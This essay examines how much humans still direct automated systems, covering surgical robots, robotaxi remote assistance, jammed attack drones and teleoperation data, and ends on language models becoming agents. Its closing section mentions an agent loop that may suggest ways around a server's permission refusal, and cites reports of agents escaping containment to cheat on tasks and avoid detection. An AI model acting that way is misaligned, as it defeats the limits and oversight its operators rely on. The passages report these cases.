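The lack of a rival is the condition least likely to carry over to most uses of AI. TEPCO can take until 2037 to begin large-scale debris removal without losing the reactor to a faster competitor, but a software company that moved so slowly would lose its customers. Human direction of AI would be as protected from competition as hot cells are mainly in work with a single owner and no pressing deadline, such as nuclear decommissioning.

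## Surgical robots: how much the surgeon still does

Surgery is a harder test of human direction than hot cells, because hospitals can choose between competing robots or operate without one. The most successful surgical robot, da Vinci, still moves only when a surgeon moves its controls. Surgeons used it for about 3.15 million operations worldwide in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*).

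### How da Vinci works

The da Vinci surgical robot, made by the California company Intuitive Surgical, follows the same leader-follower principle as Goertz's arms. Robotic arms beside the patient hold a camera and thin instruments, which enter the body through small cuts. The surgeon sits at a console a few metres away, watches a magnified three-dimensional picture and moves two hand controls. A computer translates these movements to the instruments. By pressing a pedal, the surgeon can steer the camera with the same controls.

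The computer scales down the surgeon's movements. At a setting of three to one, moving a hand three centimetres moves the tip of the instrument one centimetre, and a slip of 1.5 millimetres becomes half a millimetre. The computer also filters out tremor. A hand's natural tremor repeats roughly ten times a second, which is faster than a surgeon's deliberate movements, so the filter can suppress the fast movements and let the slow ones through.

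In ordinary keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, the surgeon holds a rigid rod that pivots where it enters the body. Yee and colleagues point out that such a rod can move in only four ways instead of six: it can tilt in two directions, twist, and slide in and out. Da Vinci's instruments have a small wrist near the tip, which restores the two missing movements.

None of this helps the machine decide where to cut. The instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop, and the console locks them if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer. Recent improvements have kept this arrangement. In September 2026, Intuitive announced European clearance for da Vinci 5 instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Goertz had considered such feedback important 60 years earlier.

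Da Vinci's developers first wanted surgeons to operate on wounded soldiers from a distance. According to *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*, they turned to keyhole surgery once they saw how hard remote operations would be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the robot in 2000, according to Medical Brief. People teleoperate in a hot cell because they can't safely go in. A surgeon could stand beside the patient and operate by hand, so surgeons and hospitals chose teleoperation for other reasons, such as finer control in a small space.

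### Robots that cut to a plan

Some early surgical robots were not teleoperated. Surgeons first used Robodoc on a patient in 1992, eight years before da Vinci was approved. Before a hip replacement, the surgeon used a scan of the thigh bone to plan where the implant would go. The surgical team then fixed the bone in place and registered its position, and the robot milled the cavity while the surgeon watched. Robodoc's successor, TSolution One, prepares bone for knee and hip implants in much the same way.

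Laser eye surgery is similar. As *Surgery 4.0* describes it, the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in position, then lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. The surgeon supervises but doesn't guide the beam by hand.

The most thorough survey of how much surgical robots do by themselves is *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024). They screened 37,981 FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and read 6,445 full reports. After grouping versions of the same machine, they had 49 robots, and they gave each one the autonomy level of its most autonomous function.

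| Level | How the surgeon and robot divide the work | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | The surgeon selects a task and supplies the details, and the robot carries out preprogrammed actions | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the patient, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out | 3 |
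| 4. High-level autonomy | The robot chooses the best plan, and the surgeon approves it and supervises | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without needing approval | 0 |

The most autonomous group, level 3, had three robots: one that takes prostate biopsies, one that harvests hair follicles for transplants, and TSolution One. Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, and the FDA did clear three of the four level 2 robots in 2017 or later. But it had first cleared all three level 3 robots by 2015 and cleared no new ones in the following eight years.

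These figures count robot models, not operations. They also leave out robots that deliver radiation, because those don't need an incision. The levels are partly a matter of judgement, since *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at level 4.

Newer clearances follow both patterns. Surgical Robotics Technology's *FDA Approved Surgical Robots*, last updated in June 2025, includes da Vinci 5 and two machines for more automated work. One, HYDROS, uses AI to help plan the removal of prostate tissue, which it then automates. The other, Monogram mBôs, prepares bone for knee implants. In December 2025 the FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo for urological operations, according to Urology Times (2026). Hugo is a rival to da Vinci, and its surgeon also works from a console.

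### Stitching bowel and clipping gallbladders

Surgery on soft tissue is harder to automate than surgery on bone because soft tissue stretches, slides and moves as the patient breathes. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) performs one demanding task, sewing two ends of bowel together. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues built it from two robot arms, one with a motorised suturing tool and the other with a camera (*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, 2022).

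STAR's software waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, maps the tissue and proposes two stitching plans. The operator chooses one. The robot then places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight. It maps the tissue again after each stitch and prompts for a new plan if the tissue has moved more than three millimetres. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position and has the robot try again.

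The researchers first tested STAR on artificial bowel that moved as it would in a breathing patient. Four surgeons performed the same task with the da Vinci robot and with hand-held laparoscopic tools.

| | STAR | Surgeons with da Vinci | Surgeons with hand-held tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 55 minutes | 32 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
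| Variation in stitch spacing, relative to the average | 26% | 41% | 45% |

STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did, but it was much slower than those using da Vinci. The comparison of spacing slightly favours the robot because it aimed for exactly three millimetres between stitches, while the researchers asked the surgeons to sew as they would in a patient. Surgeons using da Vinci placed their stitches about half as far apart as STAR did.

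STAR then operated on four live pigs. It placed 86 stitches, and the operator had to correct 29 of them. For safety, the operator also had to approve firing the needle, even for stitches that needed no correction. A surgeon who operated on a fifth pig by hand repositioned the needle 9 times in 21 stitches, which suggests that the robot's aim was at least comparable. But STAR took an average of 62 minutes, including about 19 for planning and supervision, while the surgeon took 26.

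A week later, the robot's joins and the surgeon's join had healed similarly, but two of the robot's four leaked at less than a fifth of the pressure that the surgeon's withstood. The pig experiment included only one hand-sewn join, so it can't show whether STAR is better or worse than a surgeon.

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University, automated a longer sequence of steps on pig gallbladders outside the body, without human intervention. One part of the robot's software uses camera images to choose an instruction in words, such as to move the left gripper closer. A second part turns the instruction into movements. If the robot misses its target, the first part can issue a correction.

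The team trained this software on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 gallbladders, according to the *SRT-H* project page. In some, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover. The robot then completed the procedure on all eight new gallbladders in the test. According to The Robot Report, the procedure involved 17 tasks, and the robot took longer than a human surgeon.

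Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive, but the robot's true success rate is still very uncertain. Even if it were only 69%, the robot would succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Long procedures also demand very reliable steps, which makes the ability to recover from failures very important. A robot that completed each of 17 tasks 99% of the time and could not recover from failures would finish the whole sequence only about 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84).

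The experiment also covered only the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal. The gallbladders had no blood flow and didn't move with a patient's breathing, although the team tested the system with red dye in place of blood.

Later tests in live animals show progress, but the robots also needed more help. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* reports that Toumai, a robot from Shanghai MedBot, removed a pig's gallbladder and completed 88% of the steps on its first attempt. It adjusted itself to finish the rest with minimal correction. In 2026, Yee and colleagues trained a system on recordings of a surgeon's hand-held instruments, and it removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. A surgeon had to tell it when to start each new phase of the operation, because its phase-recognition software didn't work with the camera used in the live operations.

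No robot appears to have reached this level of autonomy on soft tissue in people. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that found the more advanced demonstrations only in animals or in tissue outside the body. Researchers have been more cautious in human trials. Uday Devgan and colleagues operated on ten patients in the first human trial of robot-assisted cataract surgery, with Devgan at the controls, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Performs World-First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025). The system uses AI to identify tissues in the eye and help guide the arms, and its makers hope to automate more, according to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*.

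### Operating from far away

Surgeons have also returned to the original idea behind da Vinci, which was to operate from a distance. In 2001 Jacques Marescaux used a teleoperated robot called Zeus to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg while he was in New York. The delay between moving the controls and seeing the result was about 0.16 seconds.

Delay is a weaker reason for autonomy on Earth than on the Moon. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs only about 0.1 seconds to cross 10,000 kilometres of cable and return, plus some time for processing. In the experiment on delay and remote surgery, people began pausing after each movement to see its result only when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. A shorter delay could still be dangerous if a vessel starts to bleed, but it wouldn't force a surgeon to hand over whole steps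 to the robot. On Mars, where a signal's round trip takes at least six minutes, a robot would have to control bleeding by itself.

A broken connection is a stronger reason for autonomy on Earth. If the connection drops, a purely teleoperated robot can only stop, which may be the wrong thing to do halfway through closing an artery. It would be safer if the robot could at least finish applying a clip or keep pressure on a wound until someone took over. A remote hospital with no surgeon has the most to gain from a robot that can work alone, but if the robot fails there, nobody on site can finish the operation.

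Developers of new machines are still starting with teleoperation. In July 2026 a team reported using two teleoperated humanoid robots to complete two operations in a preclinical trial, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot-human and robot-robot setups* reports that the team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery and is still working on the delay over longer distances. The researchers also want to develop an autonomous surgical assistant, so they may eventually use the same hardware for both teleoperation and autonomous work.

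### Why the surgeon is still at the controls

Variation between patients is probably the main reason da Vinci has stayed under direct control. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* calls anatomy the main source of difficulty and compares it to the road in autonomous driving. Organs differ from person to person, can look alike, and change shape during the operation. Even STAR, which replans as it works, needed twice as many corrections per stitch in live pigs as on artificial bowel.

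Whether surgeons give up direct control seems to depend less on how serious a mistake would be than on whether a machine can follow a plan reliably. A laser can damage someone's sight and a milling robot can ruin a bone, yet surgeons let both work without steering them. Bone keeps its shape and the surgeon can hold an eye still, so a plan made beforehand remains accurate.

Device approval rules also make it easier to sell a robot that a surgeon controls. Makers of 44 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues studied used the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a new teleoperated robot has many earlier ones to compare it to. The FDA might put a level 4 or 5 robot in its highest risk class, which would require a slower and more expensive review. Some people also worry that such a robot would be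 practising medicine, which the FDA does not usually regulate.

But these rules haven't kept surgeons in direct control of everything. TSolution One also used the 510(k) route, and the FDA accepts robots at levels 2 and 3 because the surgeon decides which automated actions or plans to carry out. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which companies make changes that each seem small but eventually add up to a very different device. The approval process may therefore hinder a sudden move to full autonomy more than it hinders gradual automation.

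Liability gives manufacturers a similar reason for caution. While the surgeon controls the robot, responsibility for the operation rests mainly with clinicians and hospitals. If the robot started making decisions, an injured patient would have a better reason to blame its maker. Nordqvist reports that a 2026 white paper from SAGES, a society of American surgeons, names AI developers among those who might share responsibility. The paper also calls for clearer standards on testing, patient consent and monitoring. A company could insure against such claims, but the cost would be hard to predict before anyone knew how often its robot made mistakes.

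Surgeons and robot makers also have financial reasons to keep surgeons operating. In the United States, insurers usually pay the surgeon and the hospital separately for an operation. The hospital buys the robot, but surgeons strongly influence which one it buys and are unlikely to favour a machine that threatens their income. Intuitive earns most of its revenue from instruments, supplies and service, so it benefits when surgeons do more operations and has little to gain from replacing them.

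Replacing a surgeon might not save much money. Suppose an operation costs $20,000, including a $2,000 fee for the surgeon. A robot that did the surgeon's entire job for free would cut the cost by 10%. But if it worked as slowly as STAR did in pigs, the operation would take 36 minutes longer. At $40 a minute for the operating theatre, the extra time would cost $1,440, most of the $2,000 saved. A robot that automated a few steps while the surgeon stood by would save even less, unless it also made the operation faster or safer.

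Gary Guthart, Intuitive's former chief executive, and the roboticist Ken Goldberg proposed "augmented dexterity" in 2024 as a way to bring some automation into surgery, R&D World reports. A robot would display its planned movements over a live image of the patient, and the surgeon would watch closely and give final approval before it carried them out, according to CITRIS's *Goldberg proposes robot-assisted surgery in new paper*. The surgeon would therefore approve some movements instead of making them. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), a paper on robots that remove damaged tissue, describes augmented dexterity as a "palatable alternative" to supervised autonomy.

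Automating routine steps could weaken surgeons' ability to take over from a robot. Nordqvist points out that trainees build their skills on these steps, which are likely to be the first that robots automate. A surgeon who had rarely stitched by hand would be poorly prepared to take over when a robot failed to place a difficult stitch. Hospitals could preserve the skill through simulators or by having trainees do some operations without automation, but they would have to pay for the extra time.

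Da Vinci shows that a machine under an expert's direct control can succeed commercially for more than 25 years. Competition hasn't yet reduced the surgeon's role, because rivals such as Hugo also need a surgeon at the console and nobody sells a robot that can do the same operations alone. The economic pressure to reduce that role would grow if robots became reliable enough for one surgeon to supervise several operations at once. In the $20,000 example, splitting one surgeon's $2,000 fee between four simultaneous operations would reduce the cost of each by $1,500, or 7.5%. The saving could be much larger in work such as programming or legal research, where the expert's time may be most of the cost.

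## Cars, drones and robots: when remote control gives way

Robotaxi companies already have one employee support dozens of driverless cars, while nobody yet sells a surgical robot that would let one surgeon oversee several operations at once. Military drones and general-purpose robots are also coming to rely less on human direction. The main reason for taxis is the driver's wage, and for drones it is that an enemy can attack the radio link. In robotics, developers use recordings of operators' movements to train robots to work without an operator.

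### Driving a car and answering its questions

A remote driver steers and brakes from a desk while watching the car's cameras, whereas a remote assistant gives advice when a self-driving car requests it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the second arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. A truck that meets an unusual road closure can request advice from a specialist, but it follows the advice only when it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck pulls over.

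Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven US companies in 2026, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about four metres in that time. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds to its staff in the United States and 0.25 seconds to those in the Philippines. Delay matters less for advice because the car can check a suggestion against what it sees when the suggestion arrives. In one example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

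Tesla's staff can suggest a new path to the car. As a last resort, they can also drive it remotely, starting from a standstill and never exceeding 10 miles an hour. At that speed, the car travels only 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. It has built a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 staff had used it only in training.

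Low speed doesn't remove the risk. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that one of Tesla's crash filings was formally classified as a remote operator collision. Tesla may come to depend more on its remote staff. In September it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. If one gets stuck, a passer-by or police officer can't simply get in and drive it away.

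Remote assistance doesn't fit neatly under either "in the loop" or "on the loop". Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars rather than monitoring them for problems. A request usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to await one from another car. The work ranges from checking whether a passenger has left a mess to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Because the car's software initiates each request, this arrangement catches only the problems that the software detects and misses errors it makes with high confidence.

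Remote assistants can also be wrong. The companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car should be able to reject a path blocked by a cyclist it can see. But when it asks for help because it can't interpret what it sees, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

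### How often cars ask and how many people answer

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene. Waymo says only that requests for help per mile have fallen over time and that its cars resolve the vast majority of them before a human agent answers.

The best public figures are therefore old ones from Cruise, a General Motors company that has since stopped running robotaxis. In 2023 its cars started a remote session every four to five miles and spent 2 to 4% of driving time in these sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, which quotes CNBC. Cruise had roughly one human agent for every 15 to 20 cars on the road and answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds.

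If each car needs help 3% of the time, one agent working without a break could in theory serve 33 cars. But some requests arrive together, so a company that wants to answer quickly needs spare staff. The table shows how fleet size affects staffing, assuming that cars need help independently. Staffing is set at three standard deviations above the average number of simultaneous requests, which is enough for all but rare peaks.

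| Cars on the road | Average number needing help at once | Agents on duty | Cars per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 7 |
| 200 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 83 | 24 |

A large fleet needs fewer remote human agents per car even if its software is no better, because random peaks in requests for help are smaller relative to the average. This assumes that cars need help independently of one another, which is false when one event affects many cars at once. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the company said that slow responses had added to congestion.

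Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. Waymo keeps its actual staffing ratio confidential, and 43 is probably too high because some cars are always parked, charging or under repair.

Mileage gives a fairer comparison with Cruise. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,600 were driving at once, or 23 for each agent. That is only slightly above Cruise's 15 to 20, so much of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from counting parked cars. Even so, the fleet completed about 34 paid trips for each hour an agent worked, while an ordinary taxi driver might complete two or three an hour.

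Tesla gave Markey no staff numbers, so nobody outside the company can work out its ratio of staff to vehicles. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated Tesla's robotaxi fleet at 1,000 vehicles in October.

According to Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars because they were concerned about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs. They have since loosened the rule.

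### What each extra car saves

Suppose a remote operator costs $30 an hour, including overheads, and each car runs 50 hours a week. The cost of remote staff per car is then $30 an hour divided by the number of cars one operator supports.

| Cars per operator | Cost per car per hour | Cost per car per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $78,000 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $26,000 |
| 20 | $1.50 | $3,900 |
| 43 | $0.70 | $1,800 |
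| 100 | $0.30 | $780 |

Waymo's vehicles now cost around $70,000 each, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). If every car needed its own remote operator, a company would pay more for the operator each year than it paid for the car. Driving every taxi remotely would save nothing on wages, except perhaps by hiring people in countries with lower wages or cutting the time that drivers spend waiting for passengers.

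The savings shrink quickly after that. Going from one car per operator to three saves $52,000 per car each year, but going from 43 to 100 saves only about $1,000. Gizmodo reported that Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that assistance 2 to 4% of the time was already low enough that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", especially since it was useful to have people review some situations. Wages give companies a strong reason to stop steering each car, but little reason to eliminate the last few people who answer questions.

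Other costs soon matter more. A $70,000 car that lasts five years costs $5.38 per working hour if it works 50 hours a week, but $2.69 if it works 100. Doubling its hours therefore saves more than raising the number of cars per agent from 20 to about 40. This fits the cost model in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024), which drew on observations of working services and 27 interviews. The researchers found that annual mileage and the share of time a car is in use would most affect whether robotaxis could compete. Costs were also highly sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number was low, but companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly.

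Besides remote assistants, robotaxis need workers to clean and repair the cars, help customers, and go out to cars that are stuck. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) argue in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* that automation changes the operator's role instead of eliminating it. In the 2024 model, however, replacing ordinary taxis with robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76%, though the remaining jobs tended to pay better. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports that a later study by the same group found that companies split some of the driver's tasks among several workers, merged others into new or larger jobs, and created new support roles.

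Robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in both the United States and China. The driver accounts for more than half the cost of a standard taxi, according to the IEA, but robotaxi companies spend more on sensors, computers, maintenance and control centres. The world's robotaxi fleet nevertheless more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000. Investors are funding the expansion because they expect hardware to keep getting cheaper. Waymo's first commercial model cost over $100,000, and Baidu says it can now make a robotaxi for under $30,000.

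Private cars have developed differently. In 2021 Mercedes-Benz introduced a system that let drivers take their eyes off the road in slow motorway traffic, provided they could take over within ten seconds. It dropped the system from its latest model update in early 2026, and BMW reportedly plans to do the same. The IEA describes a wider shift towards cheaper systems that the driver must supervise constantly, though interest in the Mercedes approach is growing in China. The Mercedes system saves no wages because it still needs a driver, and the manufacturer has to pay for extra backup equipment and take legal responsibility while the system drives. Carmakers also have much less to gain from removing the driver of a private car altogether, because that driver is unpaid.

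### Drones that lose their pilots

The pilot of a small attack drone typically steers by radio, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can't pick out the pilot's commands or the pilot loses the picture. This often happens near the end of the flight, because armies put jammers close to whatever they want to protect. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

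One answer is to automate a drone's final approach. The pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and software then tracks the target and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Battlefield figures are hard to check, but even a much smaller improvement would give commanders a strong reason to use the software.

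Under this arrangement, a person still chooses the target, but if the link fails, nobody can call the drone off when a civilian comes into view.

Jamming doesn't always lead to autonomy. Both Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the picture and the commands without radio. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it lets the pilot steer until impact. Armies, like nuclear plants, have accepted the drawbacks of human control when it was the most reliable way to do the job.

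Delay is a greater problem for large drones that pilots control by satellite from another continent. The lag can exceed a second, which makes landing difficult. For years, the US Air Force therefore had a crew near the runway handle take-off and landing while a distant crew flew the rest of the mission. It later added automatic take-off and landing, which reduced the need for the local crew.

Skilled pilots are also scarce. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said it used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. Ukraine's security service said some of them switched to AI and continued along a planned route after losing their signal. With one pilot per drone, an army can't fly more drones at once than it has pilots. Automating only the last stretch can make the job easier to learn, but someone still has to fly each drone there. If a pilot can hand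 one drone over to AI and launch the next, the army can have more drones in the air than pilots.

A robotaxi company saves money by reducing supervision, but it can choose to keep more staff, and its cars can pull over if the connection fails. A drone can't stop mid-attack to wait for advice. An army whose drones depend on a link that the enemy can cut may lose the drones and the battle, so it has less freedom than the company to keep a person in control out of caution. Rules on autonomous weapons might change that.

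### How remote control trains its replacement

In robotics, the operator's work has a second use as training data. While a person teleoperates the robot, a computer records what its cameras see and how the operator moves the controls, many times a second. A model then learns to predict the operator's movement from the pictures. In simplified form, training adjusts the model π to make this total as small as possible:

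Σ | π(*oₜ*) − *aₜ* |

Here *oₜ* is what the robot observes at moment *t*, including the camera images and the positions of its joints, and *aₜ* is what the operator did at that moment. The sum covers every recorded moment. Once the predictions are good enough, engineers can disconnect the operator's controls and send the predicted movements to the robot.

A well-known weakness of copying is that small errors can build up. If the model moves the gripper slightly wrong, the camera shows a scene a little different from any in the recordings, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the robot can end up somewhere no operator ever put it. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) by having the model predict a short sequence of movements at a time, which leaves fewer chances for errors to accumulate.

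Their robot, ALOHA, has two pairs of leader-follower arms, much like Goertz's. For most tasks the team recorded 50 demonstrations, about ten minutes of movement in all. The trained robot then put a battery into a remote control in 96% of its attempts and opened a small lidded cup in 84%. It threaded a cable tie through its loop only 20% of the time, even with 100 demonstrations, because the two arms had to meet precisely in mid-air and a small error made them miss.

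Ten minutes of demonstrations teaches a robot only one skill in one setting. The surgical robot SRT-H needed about 18,000 demonstrations to learn part of a gallbladder operation. Google DeepMind wanted its first Gemini Robotics model, released in 2025, to learn many tasks, so it spent a year recording thousands of hours of teleoperated work.

Remote operators are especially useful as teachers after the robot starts work. Suppose a factory robot packs parts by itself and an operator takes over whenever it drops one. Each intervention keeps the line moving and records what to do in a situation the model couldn't handle. The robot should fail less often after the next round of training, so the operator can look after more robots. Goertz's operators, by contrast, could do the same job for years without bringing automation closer, because nobody could turn their movements into a program that coped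 with variation.

By late 2026 the method had reached real production lines but was not yet in routine use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. At 120 attempts an hour, such a robot would fail about five times an hour. If a person needed a minute to fix each failure, one worker could support at most about 12 robots, and fewer in practice because failures would sometimes coincide. A success rate of 99% would raise that limit to 50.

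Homes are harder to automate because every kitchen is different. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with deliveries planned for 2026. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can schedule a time for a 1X employee to operate it remotely, and the robot learns from the result. If the operator costs $30 an hour, 17 hours of remote work would cost more than a month's subscription. 1X therefore can't afford to rely on remote operators for long, and customers may also not want a stranger looking around their home.

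This doesn't guarantee that the operators will disappear. Robots keep encountering unfamiliar situations in new homes and with new products, as robotaxis do in new cities. Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August 2026, and the cars kept encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A company that expands quickly may need more remote staff in total even if each machine needs less help.

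### Where people kept control and where they didn't

One clear difference between driving and work in hot cells or surgery is how often the task repeats. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, and an improvement learned from one car can be used in all of them. The tile-fitting job that researchers timed at the JET fusion plant involved only 50 installations, which gave engineers few examples to learn from and little labour to save. General-purpose robots could make rare jobs like this easier to automate if what a model learns in factories also helps it with them, because a plant would no longer need thousands of examples of its own.

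Wages also matter, mainly when they are a large share of the total cost. A driver accounts for over half the cost of a taxi ride, whereas wages were a tenth of the cost in the earlier example of a $20,000 operation. Drone pilots cost little compared with the equipment they could destroy, and armies are automating because trained pilots and reliable links are scarce.

Companies also needed a machine that was good enough to operate unsupervised. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. No similar comparison exists for robots that operate on soft tissue in people.

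Whether remote control gives way to autonomy also depends on whether a machine in difficulty can wait for help. A robotaxi can usually stop at the roadside until someone responds, so one person can look after many cars. A surgical robot that cuts an artery needs help at once, so each patient needs a surgeon until the robot can deal with bleeding by itself. A hot-cell arm can usually wait, but there are rarely enough arms at work for shared supervision to save much. A drone whose signal is jammed can't get help, so it has to finish the job alone or fail. Many AI agents that write software or do research are like robotaxis in that they can pause without much harm, and one person can answer questions from dozens of them.

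## Can an AI be highly capable without acting on its own?

Engineers spent years getting a taxi to drive without a person, but a language model, which produces only text, can start acting with a few lines of extra code. How much people would give up by keeping it as a tool depends largely on whether developers can make it highly capable without training it to act.

### From predicting text to running commands

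Developers first train a language model to predict text. They show it a vast number of documents and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Given a question about which command lists the largest files on a computer, the model will probably produce a working command, because manuals and forum posts often contain answers to such questions. The command has no effect until a person or another program runs it.

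A simple program can run it automatically:

```
history = goal + list of permitted commands
repeat:
    step = model(history)
    if step is "finished": stop
    result = run(step)
    history = history + step + result
```

Suppose the goal is to free up space on an office server. The model first produces a command to list the largest files. The surrounding program runs it and adds the list to the history, and the model produces a command to delete an old backup. If the server refuses permission, the program adds the refusal to the history too, and the model may suggest a way around it. The model only continues a text throughout, while the program supplies the goal, the memory and the access to the server.

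Changing one line turns this agent back into a tool:

```
    result = show(step), then wait for the user's reply
```

Now an administrator reads each command, decides whether to run it and types in the result. Karnofsky's two sets of instructions, one to display the best action and one to execute it, therefore differ as little in today's systems as in his sketch. Anyone who can send text to a model can write a program that executes the model's commands. In 2023, a program called AutoGPT did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.

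However, a model trained only on documents has had no practice at long tasks, so developers now provide it through reinforcement learning. They run the model in a loop like this one on many tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the model towards the attempts that scored well. When the task is fixing faulty software, for example, they score an attempt by whether the repaired program passes its tests. Removing the `run` line from the finished product doesn't undo that training.

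### The 2012 prediction in retrospect

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". The first general-purpose AI systems to reach a mass audience largely fitted that picture. The original ChatGPT, released in 2022, was built on a text predictor rather than the planner Karnofsky had imagined, but it answered questions and drafted text, and its users decided what to do with the results.

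Learning to predict human text also made these models good at interpreting what people mean. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 online discussion, one commenter recalled an old thought experiment in which a robot told to fill a cauldron floods the room, because extra water slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. The commenter expected a robot controlled by a language model to fill the cauldron and stop. This ability makes tools more useful, since a system gives better advice when it interprets the question correctly. It also makes agents easier to use, because their owners don't have to spell out every exception.

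Another commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was ultimately winning, because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. That judgement has held up well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the leading companies were focusing on agents that could plan and act across almost any task. By 2026 agents were central to what these companies sold, and they were also causing new problems. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

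Tools were therefore the default starting point for general AI, but developers went on to build agents. Karnofsky had suspected by 2016 that this would happen, writing that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools.

### Barak's intelligence forklift

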